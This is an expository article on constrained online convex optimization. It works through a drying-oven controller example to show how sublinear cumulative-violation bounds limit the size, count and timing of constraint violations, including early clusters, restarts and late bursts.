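# When violations can occur, and how densely, under a sublinear cumulative bound

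## What does a bound on cumulative violation promise?

Constrained online convex optimization is a branch of machine-learning theory that studies repeated decisions under a constraint revealed only after each decision. An algorithm, called the learner, makes one decision in each of T rounds, where T is the horizon. It tries to keep the total cost low and breaches of the constraint few and small. Researchers use the framework for advertising budgets, portfolio risk and cloud computing. Sarkar and Sinha (2025) add autonomous driving and the learning of safety constraints for language models in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*.

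A learner that must act before it sees the constraint cannot expect to satisfy it in every round. The field's theorems therefore give a weaker guarantee, that the total violation over T rounds grows more slowly than T, typically no faster than √T, so the average violation per round tends to zero.

### The protocol

A controller for a drying oven sets the heater once a minute to a power x_t between 0 and 1, and the temperature must not exceed 80 °C. With the heater off, the oven would sit at a background temperature h_t, which depends on the load and on nearby machines. Full power adds 50 degrees. h_t is not available to the controller when it sets the power.

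Every round follows the same order:

1. The learner picks a decision x_t from a fixed set of allowed decisions, with only the earlier rounds to go on.
2. The learner then observes a loss function f_t, which gives the cost of each possible decision in that round, and a constraint function g_t, which is at most zero at the decisions that meet the constraint.
3. The loss f_t(x_t) goes into the learner's total loss, and the violation v_t = max(0, g_t(x_t)) goes into its total violation.

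For the oven, g_t(x) = h_t + 50x − 80. Suppose the controller sets the power to 0.5. If the background temperature turns out to be 58 degrees, the oven reaches 83 and the violation is 3 degrees. If the background is 50, the oven reaches 75, so g_t(x_t) is −5 and the violation is zero. The loss could be the value of the output forgone by running below full power, at a price that the controller, as with the background temperature, learns only after setting the power.

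The basic model contains no probabilities. In *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024), an adversary chooses both functions after seeing the learner's decision, and the guarantee holds for any resulting sequence. An engineer can therefore apply it to an oven without modeling the load.

Theorists then track two totals. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed decision in hindsight that satisfies the constraint in all T rounds. If the background temperature peaks at 60 degrees, the highest power that never breaks the limit is 0.4, and the controller's benchmark is an oven that holds 0.4 throughout. The benchmark is this restrictive because no algorithm can keep both regret and violation small against a competitor that only has to satisfy the constraint in total over the horizon. Mannor and colleagues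 proved this in 2009, as Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) recount in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*.

Cumulative violation is the sum of the v_t. Many papers instead use the soft sum, which adds the raw values g_t(x_t), so the 5 degrees to spare in one round would cancel the 3 degrees of excess in another. Papers call both sums "cumulative constraint violation", so a quoted rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one it bounds.

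Regret and violation must both be small, because it is easy to keep either one small alone. A controller that leaves the heater off never breaks the limit, but its regret grows in proportion to T. A controller that runs the heater at full power has negative regret, but it breaks the limit every minute if the background is above 30 degrees.

### Sublinear growth, in numbers

A total grows sublinearly in the horizon T if the total divided by T tends to zero as T increases. A total that is O(√T) is at most C√T for some constant C that does not depend on T. Dividing this bound by T gives C/√T, which tends to zero as T grows.

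Suppose the oven controller has such a bound, with C equal to 10 degrees. Over 100 rounds, the bound allows a total excess of 100 degrees, an average of 1 degree per round. Over 10,000 rounds, it allows 1,000 degrees in total and 0.1 on average. Over a million rounds, or almost two years at one round per minute, it allows 10,000 degrees in total and 0.01 on average. Between 100 rounds and a million, the permitted total rises by a factor of a hundred and the permitted average falls by the same factor. Each further tenfold reduction in the average requires a hundred times as many rounds.

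### What the theorems assume

The √T results rest on a few assumptions, which Sinha and Vaze state in the standard form. The loss and constraint functions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of the graph never runs below the graph. They are also Lipschitz with a constant G, so moving the decision by a distance r changes the loss or the constraint by at most Gr. The set of allowed decisions is closed and convex and has a finite diameter D. Finally, at least one decision satisfies the constraints in every round. The oven example meets these assumptions with D = 1, G = 50 (if the loss is no steeper than the temperature) and a power of 0.4 as the decision that is always safe.

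The last assumption, known as feasibility, is the most likely to fail in practice. If some rounds required a power below 0.3 and others a power above 0.7, in an unpredictable order, violations would grow in proportion to T whatever the controller did.

The assumptions also limit how large a single violation can be, whatever algorithm the learner uses. The always-safe decision has a constraint value of at most zero, the learner's decision lies at most D away from it, and the value can rise by at most G per unit of distance. So the largest possible violation in one round, V, is at most GD, or 50 degrees for the oven, and the total violation over T rounds is at most GD times T.

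Comparing a bound with that trivial limit shows how much the constants hidden by the O-notation matter. The theorem of Sinha and Vaze bounds cumulative violation by 4GD · ln(2(1 + 2T)) · √T. At T = 100 this is about 240 GD, although the violation cannot exceed 100 GD, and the bound drops below the trivial limit only after some 1,100 rounds. At 10,000 rounds it allows an average of 0.42 GD, which is 21 degrees for the oven, and at a million rounds it still allows an average of 3 degrees. These are worst-case figures, and an actual run may do far better. But a deployed system stops at some finite T, so knowing that the average tends to zero is not enough to bound its average violation.

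Guarantees with the same rate can differ in how they limit violation in early rounds and in how they treat randomness. A horizon-tuned bound limits the violation up to any round t ≤ T by C√T, however small t is. The 2024 theorem gives a bound of this type, apart from a logarithm, because its algorithm needs T as an input. An anytime bound limits the violation by C√t at every round t. Sarkar and Sinha achieve such a bound, up to logarithmic factors, by letting the algorithm's penalty parameter change with time. When runs are random, a bound in expectation limits the mean of the total violation over all possible runs, while a high-probability bound limits the total itself in all runs outside a set of probability δ. Yu and colleagues prove both kinds for the soft sum when the constraints are independent draws from one distribution.

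### The known rates

Mahdavi and colleagues (2012), among the first in this line, studied a fixed constraint that the learner knows in advance. They allowed violations to avoid projecting each decision onto the permitted set, which takes a lot of computation. *CLASP* (Ferreira, Soares and Xavier, 2026) classifies the early work by which sum it bounds. In its account, Mahdavi and colleagues bounded the soft sum at order T^(3/4), and Yu and Neely (2020) reduced that bound to a constant. For constraints that change arbitrarily from round to round, Guo and colleagues (2022) bounded the cumulative violation itself at T^(3/4), and Sinha and Vaze (2024) lowered this to √T log T.

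Yu and Neely's constant bound on the soft sum does not carry over to cumulative violation, though it looks like the best entry of all. The obvious way to convert a guarantee on the soft sum is to run the algorithm on the clipped function max(0, g_t), which is still convex and Lipschitz and whose soft sum is the cumulative violation. But Yu and Neely rely on Slater's condition, which requires a decision that satisfies the constraint with a strictly positive margin, and no such decision exists for a clipped function because it is never below zero. Sinha and Vaze do not need Slater's condition, and clipping is the first step of their algorithm.

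Vaze and Sinha (2025) made more recent progress using geometry. Their algorithm, from *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*, takes a gradient step to reduce the loss and then projects the result onto the set of decisions that satisfy every constraint seen so far. Each new constraint can only shrink this set. The violation in a round is at most G times the distance from the learner's decision to the newly shrunken set, so a bound on the total length of these projections also bounds cumulative violation. The argument is short when there is a single dial, as in the oven. The permissible powers start as an interval of length 1, and each violation cuts a piece off it, so all violations together come to at most 50 degrees, however long the oven runs.

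With two dials, the set is a region of the plane, and Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, track both its area and its perimeter. Let p be the length of a projection and w the width of the old region along the line where the projection lands. The new constraint removes an area of at least pw/2 and shortens the perimeter by at least √(p² + w²/4) − w/2. If w is smaller than p, the perimeter shrinks by at least p/2, and since the perimeter is finite, the total length of these projections is at most a constant. If w is larger, the area loss times the perimeter loss is at least p³/4, and Hölder's inequality (a standard bound on sums of products) limits the total length of these projections to order T^(1/3). The explicit bound is 4GD · T^(1/3). For a million rounds, this gives 400 GD, compared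 with roughly 61,000 GD from the 2024 formula.

A 2026 paper by Dhruv Sarkar and Abhishek Sinha bounds the violation of the projection method at √T, without the logarithm, for any number of dimensions d. It uses the theory of self-contracted curves, which are paths that keep getting closer to each of their own later points and must have finite length in a bounded region. The constant in that analysis can grow like d^(d/2). The newest result, in *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (Sarkar and Chakrabartty, September 2026), reduces this factor to order √(d log d). For d = 10, the factor is roughly 5 instead of 100,000, before other constants. The learner computes a point that satisfies all constraints up to the present round and plays it one round late, so the violation is at most G times the distance between successive points. The drawback is the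 computation needed to solve a constrained minimization exactly whenever the method resets.

| Result | Sum it bounds | Rate at √T regret | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues, 2012 | soft sum | T^(3/4) | fixed constraint |
| Yu and Neely, 2020 | soft sum | constant | fixed constraint, Slater's condition |
| Guo and colleagues, 2022 | cumulative violation | T^(3/4) | changing constraints |
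| Sinha and Vaze, 2024 | cumulative violation | √T log T | changing constraints |
| Ferreira and colleagues, January 2026 | sum of squared violations | √T | changing constraints |
| Balasundaram and colleagues, March 2026 | cumulative violation | T^(1/3) | changing constraints, two dimensions |
| Sarkar and Sinha, 2026 | cumulative violation | √T | changing constraints, any fixed dimension |
| Sarkar and Chakrabartty, September 2026 | cumulative violation | √T | as above, milder dependence on dimension |

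It is still unknown whether √T is the right order for cumulative violation in a fixed dimension. The best general lower bound that Balasundaram and colleagues cite for algorithms with √T regret is of order √d, which does not grow with T. In March they conjectured that the projection method keeps violation constant in two dimensions. By July they had disproved this in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026), which constructs a case where the method's violation grows at least as fast as T^((d−1)/(2d)). This is T^(1/4) in two dimensions, and the exponent approaches one half as d increases. The result applies only to this algorithm, and a different one might do better.

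All the rates in the table, including the √T bound on cumulative violation, assume that the learner observes the constraint exactly. A real oven's thermometer has some error. A steady oven with a noisy thermometer can produce the same readings as a fluctuating oven with a perfect one, so the learner can't tell from the readings whether caution is needed. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) shows that if the distribution of the measurement error is unknown, no algorithm can guarantee that both regret and cumulative violation grow sublinearly. With Gaussian noise of known size, the larger of the two must still grow at least like T(log log T / log T)² in the worst case, which is very nearly linear. The paper does achieve a bound of order √(T log T) on the largest net excess over any run of consecutive rounds, a measure that, unlike cumulative violation,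 lets rounds with room to spare offset violations.

The bound limits only the sum of the violations. If C is 10 degrees, the total excess over a million minutes of operation can reach 10,000 degrees. The theorem places no further condition on how that excess is distributed, so it allows all of it to fall in a single minute.

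## How bad can a single round be, and how many rounds can be bad?

We assume the oven's heater limits the excess in any one minute to 50 degrees, so a single minute cannot account for an excess of 10,000 degrees. The √T bound does not lower this limit.

Violations are never negative, so no single violation can exceed the sum of all of them:

v_t ≤ v_1 + v_2 + … + v_T ≤ C√T.

Combined with the largest possible violation V, this gives v_t ≤ min(V, C√T). The minimum is V once T reaches (V/C)². For the oven, with V = 50 and C = 10, that happens at a horizon of 25 rounds. A guarantee for a 16-minute run would limit every violation to 40 degrees, but one for a day or a year gives no limit below 50. A longer horizon therefore tightens the bound on the average violation but loosens the bound on a single violation until it reaches V.

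### Counting violations by size

The bound does limit how many large violations can occur. Let N(ε) be the number of rounds with a violation of ε or more. Together these rounds contribute at least ε · N(ε) to the total, so

N(ε) ≤ C√T / ε.

Setting ε = V shows that at most C√T/V rounds can be full violations.

Over a million rounds, in units where C and V both equal 1, the total violation is at most 1,000 and the average at most 0.001. A learner can satisfy the bound by committing 1,000 full violations and complying in the other 999,000 rounds, or by exceeding the limit by 0.001 in every round. The average is the same in both cases. Over 100 million rounds, the bound allows 10,000 full violations, with an average of 0.0001. As the horizon grows, the bound allows more full violations, but they make up a smaller share of the rounds.

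The bound permits the oven a total violation of 10,000 degrees in a million minutes, so the oven could run 50 degrees over the limit for 200 minutes or 1 degree over for 10,000 minutes.

The inequality does not limit how many rounds can have small violations. When ε is C/√T or less, the bound C√T/ε is at least T, and there are only T rounds. The oven could therefore run 0.01 degrees too hot in all million minutes. That is harmless if the limit protects a product that tolerates 80.01 °C, but not if a thermal fuse trips at exactly 80 °C.

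Violations of every size count toward the same total. In the example with C = V = 1, the inequality allows up to 1,000 violations of size 1 and up to 10,000 of size 0.1 or more. But 1,000 violations of size 1 use up the total, so there can't be another 9,000 of size 0.1. With 500 violations of size 1, there could still be 5,000 of size 0.1. These limits are the same whatever order the violations occur in.

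A slower-growing bound allows fewer full violations but doesn't rule them out. If the total never exceeds a constant K, there can be at most K/V full violations, however long the system runs. But if K is at least V, a full violation can still occur in any single round. For the oven, the projection method's lifetime total of 50 degrees still allows one minute at 50 degrees over the limit, whether at the start or after a million minutes.

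### Violations that cancel

The counting argument works because compliant rounds contribute zero to the total. In a soft sum they contribute negative amounts, so the argument fails. Suppose g_t(x_t) alternates between +1 and −1 for a million rounds, with V = 1. The soft sum is zero, but 500,000 rounds are full violations. Even Yu and Neely's constant bound on the soft sum allows this sequence.

Aggarwal uses this sequence to separate three measures. The soft sum at the end is 0, the largest net excess over any run of consecutive rounds is 1, and the cumulative violation is T/2. The second measure is the capacity a battery needs, if it starts full, to cover every overspend and recharge from every underspend. A battery holding one unit would last through all million rounds of the alternating sequence, so the 500,000 violations do no harm to an energy budget. In an oven, such violations can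 do harm because a cool minute does not restore a batch that burned in the minute before.

A single compliant round can also cancel many violations, because Aggarwal's model caps the size of a violation but not how far below zero a constraint value can go. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, warn that one decision with a large margin can compensate for violations in many rounds. If the oven's heater is off and the background temperature is 20 degrees, the margin is 60 degrees, enough to cancel 20 minutes at 3 degrees over the limit. Yi and colleagues conclude that results for the soft sum apply only to constraints that are cumulative by nature.

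Researchers still use violation measures that allow cancellation. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) studies constrained Markov decision processes, in which a learner acts over many multi-step episodes and tries to keep each episode's expected cost within a budget. Its main violation measure lets episodes under budget offset episodes over it. A separate theorem covers the case without offsetting, for a modified algorithm that accumulates only the positive part of each estimated violation. The proof splits an episode's violation into the error in the estimated cost and the amount by which that estimate exceeds the budget. Standard arguments handle the first part, and the change to the algorithm controls the second.

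### Sums of squares

Another way to prevent cancellation is to sum the squared violations. For a fixed constraint, *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints* (Yuan and Lamperski, 2018) gives an algorithm whose regret and sum of squared violations both grow no faster than √T. CLASP, by Ferreira and colleagues, achieves the same rates for constraints that change from round to round.

Squaring gives large violations more weight relative to small ones. One violation of size 1 adds as much to the sum of squares as a hundred violations of size 0.1, but only as much to the plain sum as ten. Yuan and Lamperski present this heavier penalty as an advantage of their measure. But if V = 1, a full violation adds 1 to either sum, so a bound of √T on the sum of squares allows 1,000 full violations in a million rounds, as the same bound on the plain sum does.

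The two bounds differ on smaller violations, which the squared measure restricts less. A violation of size ε adds only ε² to the sum of squares, so up to √T/ε² rounds can have violations of ε or more. For ε = 0.1 and a million rounds, the squared bound allows up to 100,000 such rounds, while the plain bound allows up to 10,000.

Yi and colleagues compare the sum of violations with the sum of their squares in general terms. If no violation exceeds F, then each v_t² is at most F · v_t, so the sum of squares is at most F times the plain sum. A √T bound on cumulative violation therefore implies a √T bound on the squares. In the other direction, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the plain sum to the square root of T times the sum of squares, so a √T bound on the squares gives only a T^(3/4) bound on the plain sum. Yuan and Lamperski state the same rate for the plain sum of their algorithm.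 The conversion can be exact. If every round has a violation of T^(−1/4), which is about 0.032 for a million rounds, the squares add up to 1,000 but the violations add up to almost 32,000.

Comparing the squared bound with the plain one requires units in which V = 1, because in degrees their constants have different units. Suppose the oven's squared violations have a bound of 10√T, measured in squared degrees. Over a million minutes this comes to 10,000 squared degrees, which allows only four violations of 50 degrees, while a plain bound of 10√T degrees allows 200. If the two bounds instead have the same constant when V = 1, the squared bound becomes 500√T in squared degrees and also allows 200 violations of 50 degrees.

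A squared bound can be better than a plain one if it grows more slowly with T. When the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola, Ferreira and colleagues obtain a bound of order log T on the sum of squares. With a constant of 1, this allows 13 full violations in a million rounds, compared with 1,000 under a √T bound. The plain sum could still reach about 3,700, which is more than a plain √T bound would permit. The better choice depends on whether a few large violations do more damage than many small ones.

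Yi and colleagues' own algorithm limits the plain sum of violations to order T^(1/4), with regret of order √T. If the constant is 1, that allows 31 full violations in a million rounds. Like the early work of Mahdavi and colleagues, the algorithm assumes a fixed constraint that the learner knows in advance, and it allows violations only to save computation.

### What a proof can contain beyond its theorem

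The T^(1/3) bound for the projection method with two dials comes from a stronger intermediate result. Before applying Hölder's inequality, Balasundaram and colleagues show that the projection lengths, each raised to the power 3/2, add up to at most 3π/√2, or about 6.66, in units where the diameter D is 1. This limit is the same for every T, so if violations are measured in units of GD, at most 6.66/ε^(3/2) rounds can have a violation of ε or more.

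The method can therefore make at most six full violations, whereas the published bound of 4GD · T^(1/3) alone would allow 400 in a million rounds. A short geometric argument lowers the limit from six to one, in any number of dimensions. The learner's decision always lies in the set that earlier rounds' constraints permit. If a new constraint puts the nearest permitted point a full diameter D away, every other permitted point is also exactly D away. A convex set has only one nearest point, so only one permitted decision remains, and the learner moves there and never violates a constraint again.

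The total grows with T because there can be many small violations. For example, the lower-bound construction that Balasundaram and colleagues published in July forces on the order of T^(3/4) violations in two dimensions. Each is 1/(4√T) of the largest possible size, which is 1/4,000 for a million rounds.

The table shows what each bound permits over a million rounds, with V = 1 and every unspecified constant set to 1. Each count assumes that no other violations use up the budget.

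| Bound | Full violations | Violations of 0.1 or more | Violations of 0.01 or more | Largest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain sum at most √T | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.001 |
| sum of squares at most √T | 1,000 | 100,000 | no limit | 0.032 |
| sum of squares at most log T | 13 | 1,381 | 138,155 | 0.0037 |
| sum of 3/2 powers at most 6.66 (projection method, two dimensions) | 6 | 210 | 6,664 | 0.00035 |

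Yuan and Lamperski also prove a bound on the violation in each round for their algorithm, but it needs further assumptions and does not follow from the bound on the sum of squared violations.

### When an explicit bound becomes informative

Setting C equal to V is generous, because C is often much larger than V in the theorems that state their constants. A bound of C√T on the total improves on the trivial limit V · T only once T exceeds (C/V)². The bound stops limiting a single round once T reaches the reciprocal of that threshold, (V/C)². If C is larger than V, the bound therefore never limits a single round, and it limits even the average only after (C/V)² rounds.

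The anytime bound of Sarkar and Sinha is an extreme case. They divide all functions by 2GD, so no violation exceeds 1/2, and show that the cumulative violation up to round t is at most

4√t · √(log t + 1) · (log(log t + 1) + 1) · log 4t,

with natural logarithms. The trivial limit is t/2. After a million rounds the formula gives about 865,000, although the total cannot exceed 500,000. The two are equal at about 4.11 million rounds, or almost eight years of oven operation at one round per minute. Until then, the theorem is compatible with a full violation in every round. After 100 million rounds it still permits an average of 28% of the maximum. It takes roughly 250 billion rounds to bring this down to 1%.

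Most of the excess comes from not knowing the horizon. The algorithm penalizes violations with a weight that grows exponentially in the total so far, at a rate λ_t. The total is provably at most log(4t)/λ_t, so a larger λ_t gives a better bound, but the proof also requires the squares of all the λ_t to add up to less than 1/4. With a known horizon, a constant rate of order 1/√T meets this condition. Without one, a rate proportional to 1/√t fails, because its squares are proportional to 1/t and add up to infinity. Sarkar and Sinha therefore shrink λ_t slightly faster, which produces the two middle factors in the formula. The horizon-tuned bound of Sinha and Vaze lacks these factors and drops below the trivial limit far earlier, after about 1,100 rounds.

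The size of a worst-case bound is a poor guide to which algorithm performs better. In Sarkar and Sinha's simulations of network routing, the anytime algorithm outperformed the horizon-tuned one, although its bound was about 28 times as large at a million rounds. They also describe a variant whose bound depends on the gradients of the clipped constraints. These gradients are zero in rounds where the learner stays strictly under the limit, so the number of rounds at or over the limit in effect replaces t in the bound's √t factor. If 10,000 of a million rounds are at or over the limit, that factor drops from 1,000 to 100.

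By contrast, the bound of 4GD · T^(1/3) falls below the trivial limit of GD · T once T exceeds 8. At a million rounds, it allows an average of 0.02 degrees per round for a system with the oven's GD of 50.

That bound holds only in two dimensions. In higher dimensions, the factor that depends on the dimension can decide whether a √T bound is useful in practice, because the number of rounds needed before the bound is informative grows with the square of the constant. With ten dials and no other constants, the analysis with self-contracted curves gives a factor of 100,000, so its bound would become informative only after about 10 billion rounds. Sarkar and Chakrabartty's factor is 5, so their bound would become informative after 25 rounds.

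## When can the violations come: at the start, in bursts, or after a long clean record?

With C and V both equal to 1, a √T bound allows 1,000 full violations in a million rounds. It matters a great deal to the oven's operator whether they all come on the first day, one at a time over two years, or in a row after a year with none.

Let S_t be the total violation after t rounds. A bound allows a sequence of violations if S_t stays at or below the bound's ceiling in every round. A horizon-tuned bound has a flat ceiling of √T, while an anytime bound has a ceiling of √t, which starts at 1 and rises. C and V are 1 in the constructions below, except where they involve the oven or a published constant.

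### Early clusters

Under a flat ceiling, a learner can commit a full violation in each of the first √T rounds and comply from then on, so S_t rises to √T and stays there. With a million rounds, the violations fill the first 1,000, which are the oven's first 17 hours. A theorem that bounds only the final total S_T allows the same cluster, because S_t never falls and a bound on S_T therefore applies to every earlier total too.

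An anytime bound restricts the start much more. Full violations in each of the first n rounds add up to nV, which must not exceed C√n, so n can be at most (C/V)². With C = V = 1, that is a single round. Smaller violations can continue for longer: if C = 1, a violation of size ε in every round satisfies the bound for the first 1/ε² rounds, which is 100 rounds at size 0.1 and 10,000 at size 0.01. For the oven, (C/V)² is 0.04, so no full violation can come before round 25, when C√n first reaches V.

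Violations can also decline smoothly. If v_t = 1/(2√t), the violation is 0.5 in the first round, 0.01 in round 2,500 and 0.0005 in round one million. This sequence satisfies the anytime bound because 1/(2√t) is never more than √t − √(t−1), and these differences add up to √T over T rounds. The total violation is close to √T when T is large. Since √(T/4) is half of √T, about half of the violation falls in the first quarter of the rounds, and about a tenth falls in the first hundredth.

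### Why one algorithm has a flat ceiling and the other a rising one

The 2024 algorithm of Sinha and Vaze and the 2025 algorithm of Sarkar and Sinha work in nearly the same way. After each round, the learner takes a gradient step on a weighted sum of the loss and the clipped constraint. The loss has weight 1, and the constraint has weight λ · exp(λQ), where Q is the total violation so far, with a full violation counting as 1/2.

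Sinha and Vaze fix λ at 1/(2√T), so from the first round it is as small as the last round requires. The limit on Q is 1/λ times a logarithm, so it is already of order √T in round 1 and barely grows after that. For a horizon of a million rounds, the proof's formula for intermediate rounds allows a full violation in each of the first 46,000 rounds, about a month for the oven. The same theorem limits regret to 2GD(√t + 1) at every round t, so early in a run its guarantee is much stronger for the loss than for the constraint.

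Sarkar and Sinha let λ_t start at 1/4 and fall slightly faster than 1/√t. A falling λ_t alone would break the proof, which relies on the product of λ_t and Q never decreasing. They therefore multiply the old Q by λ_(t−1)/λ_t in each round before adding the new violation. Q then overstates the true total, and the exponent in the weight becomes the sum of all past violations, each multiplied by the λ of its own round. That λ is 1/4 in round 1 and about 1/57,000 in round one million.

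An oven example shows the effect of these weights. Suppose the background temperature is steady at 80 degrees, so only zero power is safe and full power exceeds the limit by 50 degrees. Suppose also that the loss falls by 50 per unit of power, the steepest slope the assumptions allow. Each gradient step then raises the power as long as the weight on the constraint is below 1. The controller reaches full power by the third round, whatever power it starts with, and stays there until the weight passes 1.

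| Algorithm | Horizon | Full violations before the power starts to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and Vaze | 1 million rounds | about 30,400 |
| Sinha and Vaze | 100 million rounds | about 396,000 |
| Sarkar and Sinha | any | just under 200,000 |

The horizon-tuned algorithm's early cluster of violations grows with the planned length of the run, while the anytime algorithm's does not. But over a million rounds, the anytime algorithm's larger constants make its cluster more than six times as long. Making the loss a tenth as steep would only reduce the 30,400 rounds to about 21,200, because the weight grows exponentially, so the number of rounds depends only on the logarithm of the slope.

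An algorithm that is given the horizon T in advance can still have a rising ceiling. For strongly convex losses, Sinha and Vaze prove a bound of order √(t log T) at every round t. This version of their algorithm weights the constraint in proportion to the total violation so far, and uses T only in a logarithm in the weight on the loss. If every constant is 1, the bound allows full violations in each of the first 13 rounds of a million, compared with the first 1,000 under the flat ceiling.

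### Restarts

Operators often don't know how long a system will run. For this case, Sinha and Vaze suggest the doubling trick, a standard way to run a horizon-tuned algorithm when the horizon is unknown. Besson and Kaufmann (2018), in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*, trace it to 1995 work by Auer and colleagues. The learner divides time into epochs of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. At the start of each epoch, it discards everything it has learned and restarts the algorithm with the epoch's length as the horizon. The restarts come at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

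If an epoch of n rounds has a total violation of at most √n, the epochs up to the one that starts at round 2^m contribute at most

1 + √2 + √4 + … + √(2^m) ≤ √2/(√2 − 1) · √(2^m).

The factor is about 3.41. Every round t in the latest epoch is at least 2^m, so the total is at most 3.41√t at every t. The doubling trick thus turns a horizon-tuned bound into an anytime bound that is larger by a constant factor. Yuan and Lamperski quote the same factor for their algorithm, whose step size depends on T. Besson and Kaufmann calculate that making each epoch about 2.62 times as long as the last, instead of twice as long, would lower the factor to 3.33.

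The constant does not show that violations can cluster after each restart, at the start of every epoch. The learner can commit 64 full violations in a row from round 4,096, 256 from round 65,536 and 724 from round 524,288. The clusters in a million rounds add up to 2,466 full violations, within the bound of 3,414. The last cluster begins 364 days after the oven's installation, possibly after half a year without a violation.

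Such relapses happen in the oven with a steady background of 80 degrees. With the settings of Sinha and Vaze, the restart at round 524,288 returns the controller to full power for about 21,000 minutes, or roughly two weeks. By then the controller has learned several times that full power is unsafe, but each restart has erased what it learned. Sarkar and Sinha cite similar criticisms from earlier work, including that restarts waste data and cause large jumps in the decisions. In their own simulations, the version with restarts performed worst.

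How the total grows depends on when the restarts happen. If the operator resets the controller every week, each week of 10,080 rounds can begin with 100 full violations. About 1% of all rounds would then be full violations however long the oven runs, so the average would not tend to zero, even though each week on its own satisfies a √T bound. Besson and Kaufmann also observe that restarts at regular intervals typically make regret grow linearly.

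Very rare restarts cause a different problem. For an algorithm with logarithmic regret, Auer and Ortner used a schedule that restarts at rounds 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each number being the square of the one before. The epoch that starts at round 65,536 lasts more than 4 billion rounds, so a √T bound would allow about 65,500 full violations in it. If the learner committed them all at the start of the epoch, half of the first 131,000 rounds would be full violations.

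Doubling weakens a bound more if the bound grows more slowly than √T. In the stochastic setting, where rewards are random draws from fixed distributions, Besson and Kaufmann prove that doubling makes regret of order log T become at least of order (log T)². Doubling also weakens constant bounds. The projection method limits the oven's lifetime total to 50 degrees, but a million minutes contain 20 epochs, so restarting the method at each epoch would raise the limit to 1,000 degrees.

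The environment can also trigger restarts. Some algorithms need a parameter other than the horizon, such as the total error of the learner's forecasts. They double their estimate of it and restart whenever the true value exceeds the estimate. According to Sarkar and Sinha, an earlier algorithm by Lekeufack and Jordan works this way. Its restarts, and any clusters of violations that follow them, come after forecast errors have accumulated. For the oven, that could be during a spell of unusual loads, which is an especially bad time to have a controller without experience.

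### After a long clean record

An anytime bound allows few violations at the start and longer bursts as clean rounds accumulate. Suppose the learner complies for s rounds and then commits b full violations in a row. The bound requires b ≤ √(s + b), so the burst can last up to about √s + 1/2 rounds. The learner can fully violate the constraint for 1,000 consecutive rounds after a million clean rounds, and for 10,000 after 100 million.

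The oven's 200 minutes at 50 degrees over the limit could all come after a million clean minutes, or almost two years. The √t bound allows a longer burst at that point than on the first day, so it gives an operator no grounds for trusting the oven more, even if the clean record makes that trust reasonable.

The violation between rounds s and t, S_t − S_s, can be as large as √t, because the bound limits S_t to √t but allows S_s to be as small as zero. Subtracting the bound at round s from the bound at round t gives a valid limit only if the learner had used its whole allowance by round s. For example, the bound is 1,000 at round 1,000,000 and about 1,000.5 at round 1,001,000, but the total violation over those thousand rounds can exceed 0.5 if the learner had some allowance left at round 1,000,000.

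Measuring every run of consecutive rounds rules out the late burst only if the limit is small enough. Sinha and Vaze also study a problem without losses and bound the largest net excess over any run of consecutive rounds. If some decision satisfies the constraint in total over every S consecutive rounds, their bound is of order √(ST), provided S is at most T. With S = 1 and a constant of 1, this is again 1,000 for a million rounds. The limit is the same for a run of 1,000 rounds as for the whole million, so the late burst still satisfies it.

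Bursts can also recur indefinitely. Let the k-th burst consist of 2^(k−1) consecutive full violations, the last of them in round 4^k. The first burst is round 4 alone, the second is rounds 15 and 16, and the third is rounds 61 to 64. After the k-th burst the total is 2^k − 1, just under the ceiling of 2^k. The bound also holds during the burst, because when m rounds of it remain, the total is 2^k − 1 − m, which is less than the square root of the round number, 4^k − m.

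Each burst is twice as long as the one before and ends four times as late. The ninth burst, of 256 rounds, ends at round 262,144. The tenth has 512 rounds and begins after 785,920 clean rounds, about 18 months for the oven. Every burst is also longer than all earlier ones combined, so an operator who extrapolated from past damage would always underestimate the next burst.

The algorithms themselves can realistically produce a late burst of violations. Suppose the background temperature is 30 degrees, so full power is safe and the controller settles at full power without any violation. Then the background jumps to 80 degrees and stays there. With the horizon-tuned settings for a million rounds, the controller takes at least 30,400 rounds to start reducing the power, whether the jump comes in round 1 or in round 900,000, because λ is the same throughout.

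The anytime algorithm reacts more slowly the longer it has run, because the falling λ_t that gives it a rising ceiling also makes it less sensitive to new violations. If the jump comes at the start, the power begins to fall after just under 200,000 rounds. If it comes after a million clean rounds, λ_t has fallen to about 1/57,000 and continues to shrink, so the controller stays at full power for another 1.8 million rounds, or more than three years. With the published constants, even this burst is within the theorem's limit.

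### Failures that never stop

The learner can also spread its full violations out as single rounds. Let v_t be 1 when t is a perfect square and 0 otherwise. The number of full violations through round t is then √t rounded down, so the anytime bound holds at every t. These full violations come as early as the bound allows, because the k-th one brings the total to k and the bound does not reach k before round k².

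The violations become rarer but never stop. The gap after the k-th violation is 2k + 1 rounds, so near round one million there is one full violation about every 2,000 rounds, or every 33 hours for the oven. Under the smooth decline, the violation at that point is only 0.0005 per round, but the two running totals always stay within one unit of each other. A plot of cumulative violation over a million rounds would show two nearly identical curves, even though by the end one system almost meets the constraint and the other still has occasional full violations.

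The table compares the running totals. All five sequences satisfy the horizon-tuned bound for a million rounds.

| Sequence | Total by round 10,000 | Total by round 250,000 | Total by round 1,000,000 | Anytime bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full violations in the first 1,000 rounds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | fails in rounds 2 to 999,999 |
| Smooth decline, v_t = 1/(2√t) | 99 | 499 | 999 | holds |
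| Full violation at every perfect square | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | holds |
| Bursts of 2^(k−1) rounds ending at round 4^k | 63 | 255 | 511 | holds |
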